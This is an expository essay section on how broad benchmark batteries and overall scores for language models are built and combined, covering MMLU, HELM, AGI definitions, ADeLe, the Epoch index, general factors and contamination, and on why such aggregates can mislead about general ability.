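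## Broad test batteries and overall scores for language models

The ARC designers kept to one format at a time and tried to make every task in it different. Most companies that release language models instead show breadth by giving the model a large collection of tests, on subjects from law to programming, and reporting the results side by side or as one overall score. Psychologists call such a collection a battery. The choice of tests and the method of combining their scores can each change which model ranks first.

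### From GLUE to MMLU and beyond

GLUE, which appeared in 2018, has nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models passed its human reference score within about a year. Its makers then released SuperGLUE, which has eight harder tasks, and models passed its human score in January 2021. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) quote Microsoft's announcement, which called its model's result "an important milestone toward general AI".

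For both batteries, researchers usually took one network already trained on a lot of text and trained a separate copy for each task. A high score was therefore evidence of a general method, as it was for Agent57. MMLU, from 2020, came closer to testing a general agent because a single model answers all the questions, with at most a few examples as a guide. It has about 14,000 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and moral philosophy. GPT-3 got 44% right, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4 reached 86% in 2023, and a year later the best models scored around 90%, close to what MMLU's makers had estimated for specialists in each subject.

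Nobody should expect a model to score 100% on MMLU. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a curve to the best scores over time, and the curve levelled off at 94%.

Two batteries from 2022 were designed to be broader still. BIG-bench collected 204 tasks from about 450 contributors, including guessing film titles from emoji. Later that year another team picked out 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, and a model that wrote out its reasoning beat that average on 17 of them. To compare models fairly, Stanford University's HELM tested 30 of them under the same conditions on 16 core scenarios and measured seven qualities, including accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Until then, developers had tested the average model on less than a fifth of those scenarios.

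Testers now replace the tests in a battery as models master them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the company's current overall intelligence index and another 14 as "legacy" tests. The legacy list includes MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the original Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be extremely difficult and which came out only in 2025. Five of the nine current tests cover office work or coding, neither of which GLUE tested.

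### The museum of everything

Raji and colleagues compare these batteries to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain "everything in the whole wide world". Grover, a Muppet, walks through a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues argue that makers who present a battery as a test of general ability also claim to cover everything, and that their choice of tasks is no better than the museum's choice of rooms.

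The GLUE team informally asked colleagues for ideas and received about 30 proposals, but dropped many for practical reasons such as licences and awkward file formats. ImageNet's categories came from a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. More than 60% of its pictures came from a few Western countries, and an image search for "wedding" in Hindi would have produced very different pictures.

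Averaging the results creates another problem, because the same percentage can mean different things on different tasks. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

Raji and colleagues conclude that adding more tasks to a benchmark won't make it a measure of general ability. They accept that benchmarks are useful for well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they prefer that researchers build test items systematically, study a system's errors, and remove parts of the system to find out what each contributes.

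A finite set of tasks can in principle measure a general ability, much as a poll of a thousand voters can reveal a lot about millions. The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule this out, because they concern all possible problems, and the tasks people care about have much more in common than that. But pollsters sample at random from a known population, and nobody has a list of all language tasks to sample from. GLUE is closer to a convenience sample of familiar tasks.

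HELM's makers offered a practical reply. They mapped the uses, subjects and languages they thought a battery should cover, chose tests from that map, and listed what was missing. Hardt's defence of benchmarks also applies, since a battery can identify the better of two methods without defining language understanding. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that GLUE identified BERT, a Google network that influenced much later work, as an improvement on earlier methods.

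Neither reply would justify Microsoft's talk of general AI. Researchers would need either a theory of which abilities make up general intelligence or evidence that scores on the test collection predict success outside it.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*AI Evaluation* (2014) had already argued for testing machines' abilities, using tasks only as instruments to measure them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the abilities it tests from the middle level of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of correlations between people's test scores. The theory is a version of the hierarchy to which Chollet compared his degrees of generalisation.

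Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. They score ten broad abilities at up to 10% each, so a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
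| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into parts. In reasoning, finding a rule from examples is worth four points, deduction and working out what other people believe are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. The adaptation test is a card game in which the player must infer the sorting rule from feedback on each attempt, and GPT-5 got no points for it. In one test of stored memories, the tester asks the model to repeat a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide weak memory, for example by giving the model a long transcript to reread every time.

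Some test batteries describe the tasks, with examples, and let testers use the best questions available. Developers therefore can't train a model on the exact test, but two testers may give the same model different total scores.

Using a theory of human abilities raises the same problem as using IQ tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a standard procedure makes results repeatable but doesn't show that a test measures the same thing in machines as in people. Working memory and processing speed are worth 20 points here, but Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) say in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that these abilities tell us little about AI systems.

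Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a slow system can still learn, but one that can't store memories can't build on experience. Reynolds would base the weights mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with the general factor in people. Yet the paper's sample weights give storing memories only 7%, down from 10% under equal weighting, and would raise GPT-5's total to about 64%.

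Reynolds's other, more useful complaint is that a single session can't show whether an ability lasts. Testers should therefore retest the system after a delay to check whether it has kept what they taught it.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% and still forget everything between conversations, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. In August 2026, their project website still listed no model newer than GPT-5. The 57% is therefore a 2025 figure, and current models have no official total.

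### DeepMind's levels and faculties

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A system counts as "competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. The level below these, "emerging", is for a system about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. They described AlphaGo as a virtuoso in a narrow field and the chatbots of 2023 as emerging general AI.

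Using two dimensions avoids giving Deep Blue and a weak generalist the same mark for different reasons. But the proposal did not specify which tasks count or how many a system must master. If a model is a virtuoso at half the tasks and worse than most people at the rest, its level depends on how many tasks the tester requires it to master.

In March 2026, DeepMind returned to the question of which tasks to include. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who include Morris and Shane Legg, divide general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. They propose using these faculties to compare a system's capabilities with those of people. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a Kaggle contest to build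 the tests, so the battery was still only planned at that point.

Both groups started from psychology and arrived at ten items, but their lists differ. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics and speed ten points each, while DeepMind has no separate faculty for either. DeepMind counts attention and social cognition separately, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across their other abilities. Using psychology can rule out some arbitrary choices, such as a Carrot Room, but the designers still have many choices to make.

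### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues, among them José Hernández-Orallo, rate individual questions instead of sorting whole tests into abilities. Their method, ADeLe, works as follows:

1. Write a scale for each of 18 demands, with examples of each level from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven demands are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person.
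2. Have a language model rate every question on every scale. A classic puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for working with quantities.
3. Give the questions to the system being tested.
4. For each demand, keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, and find the level at which the system would succeed half the time. That level is its ability.

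Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models. The largest version of Llama 3.1 answered 62% of the questions on natural science knowledge correctly and received an ability rating of 4.3. If a tester repeated the hardest of those questions hundreds of times, the percentage would drop below 40%, but the ability rating would still be 4.3. This stability is an advantage over an ordinary score, which depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

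The scale for length deals with a related problem. If a model gets each of ten easy sums right 95% of the time, it will score about 60% on a test that gives credit only when all ten are right, which makes the arithmetic look harder than it is.

Ratings also help show what a benchmark measures. Many benchmarks failed to cover a useful range of the ability they were meant to test, or also required other abilities. Larger models mostly had more knowledge, while reasoning models improved at logic, abstraction and, more surprisingly, understanding people.

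The best evidence for the method is that it predicts results on unfamiliar tests. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a given model would answer a question correctly. On tasks and benchmarks new to the program, it predicted better than alternatives that used the question's text. In this case, a finite collection of tests provided substantial information about tasks outside it, which Raji and colleagues had doubted was possible. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

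So far the evidence comes only from written questions. Most required no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, so the battery provides little evidence about those abilities. Some scales also overlap, with abstraction correlating above 0.8 with two others. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people, but a rater has to understand a question to judge its difficulty, which will get harder as the questions become more difficult. People also wrote the levels on each scale, though Zhou and colleagues call the scales absolute because a model's measured ability doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

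### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A different approach leaves the abilities undefined and lets the scores determine the scale. Epoch AI, the research group behind the chess puzzles, does this in its Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

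where *s* says how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. With *s* set to 1, it should score 88% if it is two units above the difficulty and 12% if it is two units below.

The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new one scores 88% on a hard test. A third model took both and scored 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If *s* is 1 for both tests, the third model is two units above the old model and two below the new one, so the new model is four units above the old one.

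The formula uses only the differences between models and benchmarks, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale by convention. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations that uses the index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores resemble IQs but are unrelated to them, and a score of zero doesn't mean zero ability.

The index still works when tests are retired and replaced, since a retired test can link old models to new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, although the calculation uses no dates. But the formula assumes that one number can describe each model's capability. If a model is much better at coding than at writing prose, its index will depend on how many tests of each it has taken. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing,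 so the index measures general capability only as far as those areas represent it.

### A general factor across models

A single overall score summarizes language models well if models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. Spearman found this pattern in people, and researchers have now found it in language models. Krakauer reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) examined 591 models and found that a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in their scores. In people the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

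Krakauer used 19 models and five tests: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two mathematics tests and a programming test. The best single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. It would have accounted for about 20% if the tests were unrelated, and 100% if they ranked and spaced the models identically.

Much of this could come from progress over time, because later models were better than early ones at everything. Krakauer subtracted the average trend and measured how far each model was above or below what was expected for its release date. The factor still accounted for 77%.

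Controlling for release date doesn't remove differences in model size, since companies release small and large models in the same month. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies, including Ilić and Gignac's, in which capabilities correlated strongly with the computation used in training. Kearns likewise warns that factors of this kind often stand in for model size. Another possible cause is that all the models learn from overlapping internet text. Developers also aim at the same targets. If every company tries to raise its mathematics and coding scores, the companies with more money may do better at both, even if skill at one doesn't help with the other.

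The factor can still be useful whichever of these explanations is right. A bigger training budget may produce a model that is better at nearly everything, and a buyer can then learn something about its legal work from its science scores. But the correlations between scores depend on how companies currently build models. If the sample included the tiny networks that solve ARC grids but can't read a sentence, the correlations would weaken, as they did for the imaginary programs that each passed one IQ subtest.

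Experiments could distinguish between these explanations better than more correlations could. A researcher could train one copy of a model on extra mathematics and another on an equal amount of ordinary text, then compare their scores on law and reading tests. If the mathematics training improved those scores too, the tests would probably share some underlying ability. If it improved only mathematics, developers' choices about what to train would explain more of the correlation. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "artificial general achievement" because they found evidence of acquired knowledge but little evidence of the ability to solve new problems.

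Krakauer thinks the factor is breaking up as models specialise. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variation in scores among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from late 2024 and 2025. The second figure comes from just four models, as Krakauer acknowledges, so the drop may be due to chance.

He also reports that after he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, averaging −0.24, and takes this as a sign of hidden specialisation. But removing the factor would produce almost the same average by itself, because each model's leftover scores on the five tests must roughly cancel out, which makes the average correlation between tests about −0.25. Better evidence of specialisation is that some pairs stayed positive, with competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming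 at 0.53.

The *ADELE technical blog* argues for defining abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores in this way. Zhou and colleagues point out that extracted factors can change within months as researchers add new models, whereas a question's rating stays the same. Ratings can show what a model is good at, but only correlations can show whether its strengths tend to go together in other models.

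### How the average picks the winner

The choice of average may decide how a test battery ranks models. Suppose model A scores 95, 95 and 10 on three tests, and model B scores 60 on all three. Model A ranks higher by arithmetic mean (66.7 to 60), but model B ranks higher by geometric mean (60 to 44.9), which penalizes very low scores more heavily.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 67 | 60 |
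| Geometric mean | 45 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 25 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 60 |

A wins on the arithmetic mean, where two strong results can make up for a weak one. B wins on all the other measures, and would also win on the arithmetic mean if the third test had more than about 41% of the total weight.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, so strengths shouldn't cancel out weaknesses. He takes the ten ability scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, calculates means ranging from arithmetic to harmonic, and averages the results. GPT-5 scores 58% on the arithmetic mean (one point above the published total) but 24% on this measure, and GPT-4 scores 27% and 7% respectively.

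The zero for storing memories causes most of the fall. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%. Replacing them with 1% of full marks would have given about 39% with the same test results. Nobody can measure whether a model's memory is a millionth or a hundredth as good as a person's, so a figure that depends on the difference is of little use.

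Fourati takes it as support that his 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But the two percentages measure different things on different scales, so their closeness proves little.

His basic objection to the arithmetic mean still holds when someone uses the mean to claim generality. A translator or programmer choosing a model for their own work doesn't care about its worst subject, and the individual scores are more useful to them than any mean. But one serious gap refutes a claim that a system has *every* major human ability. Reporting the lowest scores next to the average would show such a gap without any tiny numbers.

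### Broader batteries, less stable rankings

Some batteries average ranks instead of scores, but then adding other models can reverse the order of two models whose scores haven't changed. HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another model on the same test. Suppose A beats B on two of three tests, so A's win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. Models C and D are then added, and both finish below B on every test. The order is A, B, C, D on the first two tests and B, C, D, A on the third. A now wins six of its nine comparisons, or 67%, while B wins seven, or 78%, and moves ahead of A.

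Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt studied this kind of problem in 2024 by treating each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no reasonable way of combining voters' rankings can always keep the order of two candidates independent of the others. Averaging scores avoids that problem, but errors in one test's answer key can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose model A beats model B by ten points on one test and B beats A by eight on another. If a quarter of the answers in the first test's key were replaced at random, A's lead there would shrink to about 7.5 points and B would move ahead overall, even though each test would still rank the two models in the same order.

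Zhang and Hardt examined seven batteries that average scores and 11 that combine ranks. The more the tests in a battery disagreed about which models were best, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking. If all the tests agree, their weights hardly matter, but the extra tests add little and the battery is less diverse than its list of subjects suggests.

This limits Hardt's own defence of benchmarks. Models can keep their ranking on a single test such as ImageNet when the pictures are changed, but their overall ranking on a varied battery depends partly on how its makers combined the results. The finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to measure generality by adding more kinds of test, because the most varied batteries have the least stable overall rankings.

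### Contamination and uneven results

A model may also have seen the questions during training, because language models learn from much of the public internet, where benchmark questions and answers circulate. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked for this by writing about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and the models more likely to reproduce the old questions word for word tended to drop more. Contamination had therefore inflated some scores, but the leading models dropped very little, so it couldn't explain why they were good at school mathematics.

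Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or using similar ones to catch models that have memorised answers. This works less well when a developer has trained a model on thousands of questions of the same type. A broad battery offers some protection because a developer has more to prepare for, but developers will target every test in it once the overall score matters commercially.

Averaging many tests doesn't remove flaws they share. Unrelated errors, such as a few wrong answers in one test's key and some ambiguous questions in another, may partly cancel out, but if every test is in English and multiple-choice, the average will have the same bias. Nearly half the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with no evidence of construct validity, so a battery needs such evidence for each of its tests as well as for the total.

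The newest results are still uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September. The model got 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which has research-level problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Artificial Analysis groups under office work. These percentages alone don't show that Astra is worse at office work than at mathematics, because the tests differ in difficulty, but a comparison with people would help. Very few people could solve any of those mathematics problems, so if ordinary office staff score much higher than 41.4% on AutomationBench, Astra's abilities are distributed very differently from theirs.

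Astra's release prompted Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, to say that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society notes that neither specified a definition or a test. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluids. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model produced the proof and that Astra formalised and checked it. Adding the proof to Astra's results on other tests would therefore credit Astra with the stronger model's work as well as its own.
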